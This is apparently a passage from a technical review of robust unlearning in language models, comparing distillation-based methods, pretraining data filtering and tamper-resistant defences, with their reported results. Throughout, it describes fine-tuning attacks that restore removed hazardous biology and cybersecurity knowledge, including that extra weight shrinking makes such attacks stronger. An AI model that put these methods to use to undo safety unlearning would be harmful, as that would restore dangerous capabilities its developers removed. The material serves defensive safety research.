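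To test relearning, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in the attack, kept the best result for the attacker. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student that had started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same speed as the oracle. This held at every learning rate, and for arithmetic too.

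Before the attack, the two students gave nearly the same outputs, so they had nearly the same capability cost and had forgotten Korean about equally well. If capability cost determined the speed of relearning, they would have relearned Korean at the same speed. No test of their English or Korean then could have shown which one was robust.

The experiment also suggests a limit on what stronger unlearning can achieve by changing outputs. Most unlearning losses train the model to give a rough substitute for the oracle's answers, such as a refusal or a random guess. This student learned the oracle's actual answers over a full pass through the pretraining text, and Korean was still easy to recover from its weights.

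However, these models were weak. The bilingual model's loss on English text was 4.94, meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 140. A larger, better-trained model might store its abilities differently.

### Distilling into a new network

A developer who had an oracle could simply release it. Lee's team therefore replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model, in a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill:

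1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the original model. The result is a teacher that no longer shows the unwanted ability.
2. Train a new model, starting from random weights, to match the teacher's outputs on unlabelled pretraining text. This kind of copying is known as distillation.

The experiments used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget-set text. With all three methods, the new model relearned much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle.

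Starting from random weights is the most extreme damage possible, but it did not guarantee robustness. On arithmetic, the students of RMU teachers relearned faster than those of the other two methods. The teachers' scores suggest why:

| Model | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MaxEnt teacher | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU teacher | 61.5% | 6.8% |

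The RMU teacher lost 26 points on the skills it should have kept, compared with 8 for the MaxEnt teacher, and its student was less robust. But the RMU teacher also still solved more of the forbidden problems, and a student can learn any ability that shows in its teacher's outputs.

In the comments on the Alignment Forum post about *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Fabien questioned whether the unlearning step adds much, because an RMU model behaves roughly like a detector that outputs noise on harmful text and otherwise answers normally. Distilling from it should therefore have about the same effect as using a classifier to skip the harmful text. One of the researchers replied that a teacher can also leak knowledge on harmless text. For example, a teacher that has learned that a company has data centres in two cities will give both cities a high probability in a sentence that mentions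 only one. Filtering the text and distilling from the original model did not work in a preliminary test on simple stories, though it worked better in the language task.

Neither side had tested this for RMU. If Fabien is right, the robustness comes from the fresh weights, and the unlearning method matters only because it keeps unwanted knowledge out of the teacher's outputs.

### Adjustable damage

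Unlearn-and-Distill is expensive, since the new model trains for as many steps as the original did in pretraining. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper version that damages the unlearned model only partly:

1. **Unlearn.** Apply a standard method to get the suppressed weights.
2. **Noise.** Make a copy, shrink all its weights and add random noise.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs. Stop when it regains 95% of that model's retained performance, or after one pass through the pretraining text.

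The formula for the second step is:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with, and β scales it. The mixing coefficient α sets the amount of damage. At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it is completely random, as in Unlearn-and-Distill. The main experiments used β = 0.1, so at α = 0.6 each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of the corresponding weight in N. Changing β made little difference in most cases, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked.

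Repairing a damaged model can restore the unwanted knowledge. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* used general instruction data for the repair, and the knowledge came back. UNDO guards against this by using the suppressed model as the teacher, so on Korean text the damaged copy learns to reproduce the suppressed model's useless predictions.

Lee's team scored robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to a model trained on filtered data, which is their oracle:

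$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

P is performance on the forget task after the attack. In arithmetic, even the filtered model reaches about 50% accuracy, because the attack teaches it multiplication and division from scratch. If an attacker brings the unlearned model back to 80% and the UNDO model to 65%, the UNDO model scores 0.5, because its accuracy is halfway between those of the unlearned and filtered models.

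Robustness rose with α in both tasks. An α of 0.2 noticeably slowed relearning in the language task, but arithmetic needed about 0.55 for a meaningful gain. More damage also took longer to repair. Robustness increased roughly in proportion to compute in the language task, while in arithmetic it rose faster at first. The published version of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

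Relearning slows steadily as α increases, a pattern that did not appear when researchers simply made one unlearning method stronger. But models with more damage also get more distillation, which could itself slow relearning. The oracle-matching experiment helps rule out this explanation, because its bilingual student was in effect an undamaged model (α = 0) given a full pass of distillation, and it still relearned quickly.

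Fabien found the amount of compute required disappointing. Reaching a robustness of 50% took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, whereas a developer might have hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. One of the researchers replied that the percentages are most useful for comparing noise levels, since AI companies may have faster ways to distil. The method also adds less compute for a company that already plans to distil its model.

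### What remains after the repair

If the repair succeeds, making unlearning robust mostly takes extra compute. Some capability loss is still allowed, because the repair stops at 95% of the unlearned teacher's performance, not the original model's. In arithmetic, the MaxEnt teacher had already fallen from 87.5% to 79.5% on addition and subtraction, so a student with 95% of its performance would score about 75.5%, 12 points below the original model. In the language task, the teacher was much closer to the original model, as its English loss had barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99.

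The arithmetic teacher lost 8 points when MaxEnt suppressed multiplication and division. This loss did not produce the robustness, because the teacher alone relearned quickly. The additional shortfall of up to 5% comes from stopping the repair early, and more compute could presumably reduce it.

Lee's team also varied the amount of repair. They fixed α at 0.6 and used eight thresholds for retained performance, from 0.05 to 0.33, to produce models with different balances between retaining and forgetting. They compared these with gradient difference, MaxEnt, RMU and UnDIAL, and with two methods designed to resist fine-tuning, RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the output.

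Several of the methods that use less compute had a good balance before fine-tuning but lost it quickly. The two robust methods also deteriorated considerably. After both 40 and 500 fine-tuning steps, UNDO offered the best combination of retained performance and resistance to relearning, close to that of filtered training. At a given level of retained performance, using more compute therefore gave a more robust model, so the trade-off between capability and robustness that limits low-compute methods isn't fixed. Because this comparison is between methods, it doesn't establish whether UNDO itself becomes more robust when the repair stops earlier.

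### A repair that was too short

The two synthetic tasks are far simpler than removing hazardous knowledge from a real model, so the team also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and measured forgetting on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They started from models unlearned with MaxEnt or RMU and shrank the weights by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0).

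They attacked these models with seven combinations of training data, text length and other settings, each at several learning rates. In some attacks, they first shrank the model's weights by another 5%. This made fine-tuning much more effective against RepNoise, so damaging the network can also help an attacker.

UNDO slowed relearning for both starting methods and both subjects, but the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. UNDO no longer clearly outperformed the other methods, several of which now offered a similar balance between MMLU and post-attack accuracy. It was still on the frontier for biology and competitive for cybersecurity.

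*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* attributes this to too little distillation. At α = 0.6, the repair had used about 35% of the pretraining text in the language task and 20% in arithmetic. For Gemma, the team used 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the 2 trillion in its original training. A repair of the same relative length would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. They also tried heavier damage on Gemma, and MMLU accuracy did not recover:

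| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the value that worked well on the small models, the repaired Gemma model performed no better than chance. The capability cost here reflects the damage that the repair did not undo. A developer with a small compute budget therefore faces a tradeoff between robustness and capability, even if one with a large budget does not.

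The explanation is plausible but untested. The team did not try repairing a Gemma model for longer and did not have Google's pretraining text, which may have worked better for the repair. There are MMLU scores but no attack results for the heavier doses, so it is also unknown whether α = 0.6 would have made the WMDP unlearning robust.

### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the pretraining data shows how much capability a model loses in exchange for robustness when there is nothing to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to the biology in WMDP from some models' training data and left one model's data unfiltered.

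Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The second uses a small language model to select which flagged documents to remove. The "strong" filter skips the second stage and removes everything flagged, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The "weak" filter does the same in the main phase but uses both stages for the final 50 billion tokens.

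A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues left out the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which they never showed the model the options together and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options unseen | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
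|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the models could not compare the options, filtering reduced their biology accuracy to about the level of guessing. The general scores barely fell, and the weak filter's average rose. Nearly all of that rise came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. LAMBADA scores are volatile, and a short round of training on multiple-choice questions moved them by 8 to 10 points. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU may be partly intended, because MMLU includes virology questions. These results are consistent with no loss of general capability, but small differences between single training runs can't prove it.

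O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is roughly 37 times as many tokens as in Lee's language experiment. The filtered models resisted the attack substantially throughout, and the researchers estimate that they resisted for more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

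The attack was long but not fully optimised. It used one learning rate, and the results are averages over four runs, not the best of them. It used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run a few thousand more steps, and expect obtaining good training data to be the main obstacle. Later researchers have questioned how much protection filtering provides.

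Filtered models can also still use information given in the prompt. They did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false biology to models that lacked the real knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material during an attack, but their biology scores before the attack often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. Overall, adding false papers had no clear benefit over just leaving the real knowledge out.

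If filtering causes little or no capability loss, robustness does not inherently require that loss. The developer has to use more compute instead. The filter itself added less than 1% to training compute, but a developer who already has a model would have to retrain it from scratch.

### How much damage is necessary

Lee has since argued that this expense is probably unavoidable for a model that has already learned the material. Training produces weights that support many abilities at once, rather than putting each ability in its own part of the network. Most unlearning methods change those weights very little, so an attacker only has to reconnect the suppressed outputs to a structure that is still intact. Removing an ability permanently would mean rebuilding that structure, and the cost would depend on how much of it has to change.

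On this view, robust unlearning requires enough damage to the network, but the developer must also restore the other abilities and check that the unwanted one doesn't return under attack. Lee suspects that no method will be both cheap and robust against a determined attacker, and that the search for one may be misguided. He presents this as an intuition he drew from the experiments.

There is good evidence that damaging a network is not enough to make unlearning hard to reverse. The students distilled from the RMU teacher started from completely random weights and still relearned arithmetic faster than other students, because the teacher's outputs still carried too much information about it. A collapse in performance is even weaker evidence that unlearning will last, since Xu and colleagues restored models that gradient ascent had reduced to zero accuracy.

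The claim that damage is necessary has less support. UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so its results show how robustness changes with damage to the whole network, but not that the damage has to be spread so widely. Fabien suggested adding noise only to the weights that matter most for the unwanted ability, and one of the researchers agreed that this could make the method much faster. Nobody in the exchange reported trying it.

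Two methods, CIR and MCU, seem to achieve robustness with very little disruption, and neither needed a long repair. If those results hold under stronger attacks, they count against the idea that robust unlearning must require a large share of pretraining compute.

They don't show that unlearning can work without damage, because a low capability cost can hide a large change in the weights. CIR may disturb the network considerably in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. If "damage" includes any change to the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, unlearning requires it almost by definition. The disagreement is over whether the damage must also break so much else that repairing it takes a lot of fine-tuning.

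The experiments are hard to compare directly because they use different attacks. CIR and MCU were tested by retraining on T, a test that a model could pass by hiding each fact separately. Lee's attacker trained directly on the missing ability with millions of tokens, so hiding it piece by piece would not have helped. This attack also teaches the ability from scratch, so its results mean little without an oracle for comparison. CIR and MCU have not been compared with an oracle in this way.

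O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered models that share an architecture and differ mainly in whether they saw the biology documents. A researcher could apply CIR, MCU and UNDO to the unfiltered model, match the resulting models on MMLU, and run the 305-million-token attack on all of them and on the filtered model. If the CIR model relearned as slowly as the filtered model, heavy damage to the network would be unnecessary for this kind of knowledge. If only a heavily damaged and fully repaired model relearned that slowly, Lee's argument would be much stronger.

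The answer may differ for other kinds of knowledge. Korean made up half of what Lee's language model learned, and multiplication shares much of its machinery with addition. The CIR and MCU tests involved separate facts, each a tiny part of what a model with about 8 billion parameters knows. Lee expects the necessary damage to depend on the model's size, how long it was trained and the nature of the ability. Removing a few hundred facts with little disruption is therefore compatible with his view that removing a whole language requires rebuilding much of the network.

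## Defences trained against later fine-tuning, and the check for lost plasticity

Most unlearning methods optimise only how the model behaves at release. A developer can instead train for robustness directly, by checking at each training step how the model would behave if someone changed its weights. The defences TAR, SAM, StableUN and ILU do this. Researchers mostly report small capability losses for them, which would be evidence against a trade-off between robustness and utility. But most of those figures come from tests on the finished model, and these tests can't detect whether it has become bad at learning new things.

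### Simulated fine-tuning

Of the four defences, TAR (tamper-resistant training, 2024) trains against fine-tuning most directly. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the unwanted knowledge stays suppressed after the simulated attack. A second loss protects general ability, but it applies only to the model before the attack.

The simulation makes TAR very slow. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared TAR with other defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These included LAT, which trains the model against disturbances to its activations, and their own method, ILU. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on six harmless tasks, such as school mathematics and sorting news stories, and measured its accuracy on WMDP at three points during fine-tuning.

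| Method | MMLU | WMDP before fine-tuning | WMDP during fine-tuning | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.4% | 72% | 71% | – |
| NPO | 56.8% | 27% | 39% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 57.8% | 28% | 36% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 58.6% | 28% | 30% | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO + ILU | 57.7% | 27% | 30% | 118 minutes |

TAR took more than five days to train. It was more robust than plain NPO and kept slightly more MMLU accuracy, so this comparison gives no sign of a trade-off between robustness and capability. However, the TAR model that Che and colleagues tested could barely write fluent text, and MMLU does not measure fluency. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks is also a weaker attack than training on hazardous material.

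### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated attack with a single worst-case change to the weights. They use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), whose objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner step finds the change δ, of length at most ρ, that undoes the most forgetting. The outer step then adjusts the weights θ so that even this change does little harm. Solving the inner step exactly would be slow, so SAM approximates it by moving a distance ρ in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest:

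$$\delta^* \approx \rho \, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|}, \qquad L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta^*) \approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho \, \|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|$$

In the second formula, SAM penalises a steep forget loss as well as a high one. On a flatter loss surface, each step of a fine-tuning attack should recover less of the unlearned capability.

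Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. A value of 0.001 gave limited protection, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself. A single step of fine-tuning can move the weights much further than 0.01. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 10⁻⁵, one step on all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model covers about 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹), or 0.8, which is some 80 times ρ. SAM therefore can't check everywhere an attack might reach, so its protection depends on the loss staying flat well beyond the region it checks.

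The experiments tested SAM and four related techniques on Zephyr-7B, which scored about 64% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning. Random smoothing averages the forget loss over random weight changes. The gradient penalty discourages steep loss surfaces, the curvature penalty discourages sharply bending ones, and weight averaging combines several checkpoints. The attack fine-tuned the unlearned model for a single pass over 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set.

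| Method | MMLU | Biology before attack | After 20 examples | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |
| NPO + random smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| NPO + curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% |
| NPO + weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% |

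NPO alone lowered MMLU by about 14 points. Adding SAM lowered it by another 2 points and reduced post-attack accuracy by 13 points against the smallest attack and 8 against the largest. Weight averaging protected almost as well against the smallest attack and slightly raised MMLU. The add-ons therefore slow relearning with little further loss of MMLU, but fine-tuning on 60 examples still undid most of the unlearning in every model.

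Unlearning with SAM can reduce capability far more if training continues. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, applied NPO with SAM to MUSE-Books, a benchmark for unlearning the Harry Potter books. After a certain number of steps, the model's knowledge of the material it was meant to retain fell to nearly zero, much as it does under gradient ascent.

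The collapse may occur because SAM computes NPO's loss at weights where the forgotten answers are more probable again, so NPO's updates weaken later than usual. If this is right, SAM also makes unlearning stronger, which may explain some of SAM's robustness.

Yan and colleagues also saw NPO with SAM collapse during a relearning attack. A collapsed model answers hazardous questions badly, so anyone measuring only post-attack accuracy would mistake the collapse for robustness. Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, smooths the loss with respect to the model's activations as well as its weights, and removes conflicts between the forget and retain gradients. They report that it balances forgetting, utility and robustness better than earlier methods. Xiao and colleagues also found SAM's gains inconsistent in their work on MCU.

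### Several perturbations at once

StableUN, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Beyond Sharp Minima*, checks several nearby points. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take an ordinary unlearning step to get a temporary model.
2. Change the temporary model's weights in several ways, for example in the worst direction or with random noise, and measure the forget loss after each change.
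3. Measure how well the temporary model still performs on retained text.
4. Combine the two results into one update of the real model.

The gradients for forgetting, g_f, and for retention, g_r, often conflict. When they do, StableUN removes the part of the forgetting gradient that opposes retention:

$$\tilde{g}_f = g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r \rangle}{\|g_r\|^2} \, g_r \qquad \text{if } \langle g_f, g_r \rangle < 0$$

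Wu and colleagues added StableUN to five unlearning methods. They report that resistance to relearning improved on average by 14.6% on WMDP's biology questions and 10.1% on its cybersecurity questions. On MUSE, which covers news articles and the Harry Potter books, they measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the books, adding StableUN to NPO lowered the score on forgotten material after relearning from 39.6 to 18.4, and raised the score on retained material from 34.2 to 36.8. Across the five methods and two datasets, the score on retained material fell in only one of ten cases, by 0.8 points.

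Adding StableUN to NPO caused almost no further capability loss, but the total loss was large. The original model scored 66.2 on the retained book material, and NPO with StableUN scored 29 points lower. On the news articles, adding StableUN to NPO did not improve the post-attack score, which stayed at about 50, although the model reproduced fewer passages word for word.

The same experiments include another case in which the model's scores collapsed but fine-tuning could still partly reverse the unlearning. On the books, plain gradient ascent lowered the scores on both the retained and the forgotten material to zero. Relearning then brought the forgotten score back to 35.8, compared with 60.2 for the original model.

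### Invariance to an unrelated task

ILU (invariant LLM unlearning) is Wang and colleagues' alternative to simulating attacks. It borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training models that work equally well in different settings. They add one term to an ordinary unlearning loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w \, \ell(w \circ \theta; D) \,\big|_{w=1} \right\|^2$$

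D is a fine-tuning dataset, ℓ is the ordinary training loss on it, and w is a number that multiplies the model's outputs. The extra term is zero when scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss on D. This partial test of whether the model is already at a stationary point for that task takes little compute. If the model is at such a point, fine-tuning on the task should disturb the unlearning less.

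The dataset D was GSM8K. On Zephyr-7B, adding ILU to RMU lowered average biology accuracy during harmless fine-tuning from 58% to 35%, and MMLU accuracy did not fall (57.5% without ILU and 57.6% with it). Adding ILU to NPO lowered biology accuracy from 53% to 44% and MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points. The protection also extended to fine-tuning tasks that were not used in ILU training.

A version of ILU that trained on three datasets did worse with NPO. It lowered MMLU by 5.0 points, and biology accuracy during fine-tuning was 48%. Within the ILU family, the version that reduced capability more was easier to reverse. Using the forget set as D also worked less well than using an unrelated task, probably because the extra term then works against the forget loss.

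To explain the protection, Wang and colleagues compared the direction in which the weights moved during unlearning with the direction in which they moved during later fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. For the NPO model the cosine was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly moved the weights back along the unlearning direction. For NPO with ILU it was 0.09, so fine-tuning hardly moved them along that direction.

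A direct attack is harder to resist. In another test on Zephyr-7B, they fine-tuned each model for one pass on 60 examples from the forget set:

| Method | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 44% | 46% |
| NPO + ILU | 44% | 50% |
| RMU | 32% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 34% | 40% |
| RMU + ILU | 32% | 46% |

SAM did better than ILU here, and better than in Fan and colleagues' own experiment, where 60 examples raised accuracy to 55%. But this NPO model had forgotten much less to begin with, so the small recovery gap for NPO with SAM partly reflects incomplete unlearning.

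### Slow learning as apparent robustness

A defence that reduces plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks by fine-tuning, will look robust whether or not it protects the forgotten knowledge. Suppose a defence makes a model learn everything at half its normal speed. After 100 steps, an attacker has recovered only what 50 steps would normally recover, so post-attack accuracy is lower. But the knowledge is still in the weights, and the attacker can recover it by training for twice as long. MMLU accuracy is unchanged because the test involves no training, but legitimate users also need twice as many steps to fine-tune the model.

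Wang and colleagues did test for lost plasticity. On Zephyr-7B, adding ILU changed the average final accuracy on the six harmless tasks from 82.4% to 82.3% for RMU and from 80.3% to 81.2% for NPO. They trained until accuracy levelled off, which could hide slow learning, but they report that the ILU models generally learned at least as well at intermediate points too.

Their results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct are less reassuring than they appear, because the original model's reported average on the six tasks is almost certainly too low. Its GSM8K score is entered as 0.75 among percentages, and almost certainly means 75%. Correcting it raises the average from 75.0% to 87.4%, so the four unlearned models, at 85% to 86%, no longer do better than the original. On GSM8K, the unlearned models all scored between 55% and 57% after fine-tuning, about 19 points below the original. TAR and ILU were no worse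 than plain NPO, so the loss seems to come from unlearning rather than the added defences. Some of the loss may also be of mathematical ability rather than plasticity, since the original model could probably already solve many of the problems.

### A reference that receives the same update

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of lost plasticity to the way a defence protects retained behaviour. After a simulated attack, the defence compares the updated model with a reference model on retained text, and the loss penalises differences between them. If the reference is the model before the attack, this penalises every change that fine-tuning makes, including useful learning. The paper's method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), applies the same simulated update to the reference, so that changes common to both models cancel out.

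UMU starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning:

1. Copy the defended model, fine-tune the copy on forgotten answers for 20 steps, and record how its weights have changed after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
2. Apply each recorded change to the defended model and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model, which serves as the reference.
3. Train the defence so that the updated model still withholds the forgotten answers but matches the updated reference on retained text.
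4. After 100 updates of this kind, fine-tune each of the last five checkpoints briefly on a new task, and release the one that learns best.

If θ_φ is the defended model and Δ is a recorded change, the loss in the third step is:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_\phi + \Delta) + \lambda_R \, E_r\left[D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right]$$

Here p is the updated model's prediction for the next word of a retained text, and q is the reference's prediction. UMU takes q from the reference after the update (q_Δ), whereas the usual approach takes it from the reference before the update (q₀). The two choices lead to gradients that differ by:

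$$\nabla L_{\text{unchanged}} - \nabla L_{\text{matched}} = \lambda_R \, E_r\left[J^\top (q_\Delta - q_0)\right]$$

J describes how the model's output scores change with the defence's weights. The difference depends on how the update changed the reference's predictions on retained text, so an unchanged reference adds a pull towards undoing that change.

For example, suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a word in a retained text from 0.2 to 0.6 in both models. The penalty is then zero with a matched reference but 0.33 with an unchanged one (counting all other words as one alternative), even though the defence has caused no harm.

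Lowering the weight λ_R makes the model move less but doesn't remove this problem, because the direction of a small enough step determines whether it helps or harms learning. Li and colleagues compared the directions of the retention gradient and a new task's gradient at 21 points during training. The two conflicted throughout with an unchanged reference, but the conflict almost disappeared with a matched one.

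### What the matched reference achieved

Li and colleagues tested UMU on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, using TOFU and FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people. They added UMU to four unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, NPO and KLUE, which changes only the neurons most closely linked to the unwanted facts. For the harmful attack, they fine-tuned each model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. For the benign attack, they fine-tuned on 1,000 general instructions. For each model, they kept the attack settings that recovered the most unlearned knowledge.

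They report that, on average, UMU lowered harmful relearning by 30.4 points and benign relearning by 9.9, and raised new-task accuracy by 3.5. These averages leave out NPO, although the abstract presents them as covering all four methods. With NPO included, the figures are 23.5, 8.4 and 3.2 points. UMU had little to improve in the NPO models, because the attacks barely raised those models' scores on forgotten material.

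The 3.5 points are for AGNews, the news-sorting task that UMU also uses to choose its checkpoint, though with separate examples. For the same three methods, the average gains on three tasks not used for that choice were 2.4, 3.3 and 3.6 points, so checkpoint selection doesn't explain those gains. UMU also reduced relearning when the attacker could change all the weights, although it had trained only against a restricted kind of fine-tuning.

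UMU did not make every model robust. The forget set in the TOFU tests has 40 questions, so an attacker with 10% of it trains on about four. On the Llama model, this training brought RMU's score on the remaining questions to 88 out of 100, and UMU lowered that only to 52.

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues repeated the training with an unchanged reference and kept everything else the same. The table gives the results for gradient difference. Relearning is the score on forgotten material after the 10% attack, and new-task accuracy is measured on AGNews.

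| Benchmark and model | Relearning: no defence | Relearning: unchanged reference | Relearning: UMU | New task: no defence | New task: unchanged reference | New task: UMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama | 45.4 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 82.0% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| TOFU, Qwen | 44.8 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 84.0% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| FaithUn, Llama | 48.1 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 80.9% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| FaithUn, Qwen | 26.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 83.6% | 81.3% | 86.7% |

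With an unchanged reference, relearning was about as low as with UMU, but the models learned the new task less well than those with no defence. Tests at release did not detect this lost plasticity, which shows that they can miss a capability cost. On TOFU with Llama, retained knowledge scores were 93.1 with the unchanged reference and 92.9 with UMU, and general utility scores were 92.2 and 92.0.

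The control also shows that the lost plasticity provided little protection, and that the robustness came from something the two versions share. New-task accuracy was 5 to 6 points lower with the unchanged reference than with UMU, but relearning was only 1 to 2 points lower on Llama and about a point higher on Qwen.

A model that learns little from fine-tuning can appear well defended if it is judged by recovery alone. Over 891 steps of fine-tuning on AGNews, the score on forgotten TOFU material rose by 2.9 points in the model with no defence, by 0.9 with UMU and by 0.3 with the unchanged reference. The unchanged reference had the smallest rise, but it also learned the least from the fine-tuning.

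### A dose curve for plasticity

Li and colleagues then varied the retention weight λ_R for gradient difference on TOFU with the Llama model:

| Weight λ_R | Relearning: unchanged reference | Relearning: UMU | New task: unchanged reference | New task: UMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.1 | 30.1 | 80.3% | 83.7% |
| 1 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 74.4% | 84.6% |

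With the unchanged reference, plasticity falls steadily as robustness rises, in models that are still usable. Over the range, new-task accuracy fell by 7.1 points and general utility by only 1.3, so a developer who checked only utility would have missed most of the loss. Sweeps of ordinary unlearning methods did not show a similar trade-off between robustness and MMLU.

The trade-off disappears with UMU. From the lowest weight to the highest, relearning fell by about 32 points while new-task accuracy rose by 2. General utility fell by 1.7 points, a small loss for that much protection. The trade-off in the unchanged version came from its loss function and is not a general limit.

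The λ_R sweep raises doubts about why UMU works. Raising λ_R gives more weight to retention, so any effect on forgetting should be to weaken it. At λ_R = 0.1, where the forget loss counts most, UMU barely lowered relearning, from 45.4 to 42.9. If training against simulated attacks were the main source of robustness, it should have helped at this setting too.

Some of the AGNews scores also need checking. Those for gradient difference, RMU and KLUE, with and without UMU, are all multiples of 1/256, to within rounding. This suggests a test on 256 examples, but Li and colleagues describe a test set of 7,600 and averages over three runs. With 256 examples, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points. Results were better with UMU in every comparison, so UMU probably does help, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

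The NPO results on TOFU show a stranger pattern, with every forgetting and relearning score exactly 0.68 points higher for Qwen than for Llama, whether the model used plain NPO, SAM or UMU. Separate training runs on different models would rarely, if ever, produce this. In the same rows, SAM appears to increase relearning and lower retained scores by 5.65 points in all four settings, but this evidence against SAM should carry little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

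On WMDP and MUSE, Li and colleagues tested only RMU with the Llama model. UMU again lowered relearning and protected plasticity, improving AGNews accuracy. It slightly reduced retained knowledge and general utility, so it had a small capability cost by conventional measures.

### Robustness claims without a learning test

ILU, TAR and UMU have all been tested for new-task learning. The main experiments on SAM and StableUN include no such test, so some of the protection from those defences could come from slower learning in general. Li and colleagues did measure new-task accuracy for NPO with SAM and found it as good as for plain NPO, but those figures come from the doubtful rows.

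It is also unclear whether some methods that do not train against fine-tuning, including JensUn, CIR, MCU and spectral updates, selectively block relearning of the forgotten material or slow learning in general. The main evidence for their robustness is scores on forgotten material after an attack, which can't distinguish between the two.

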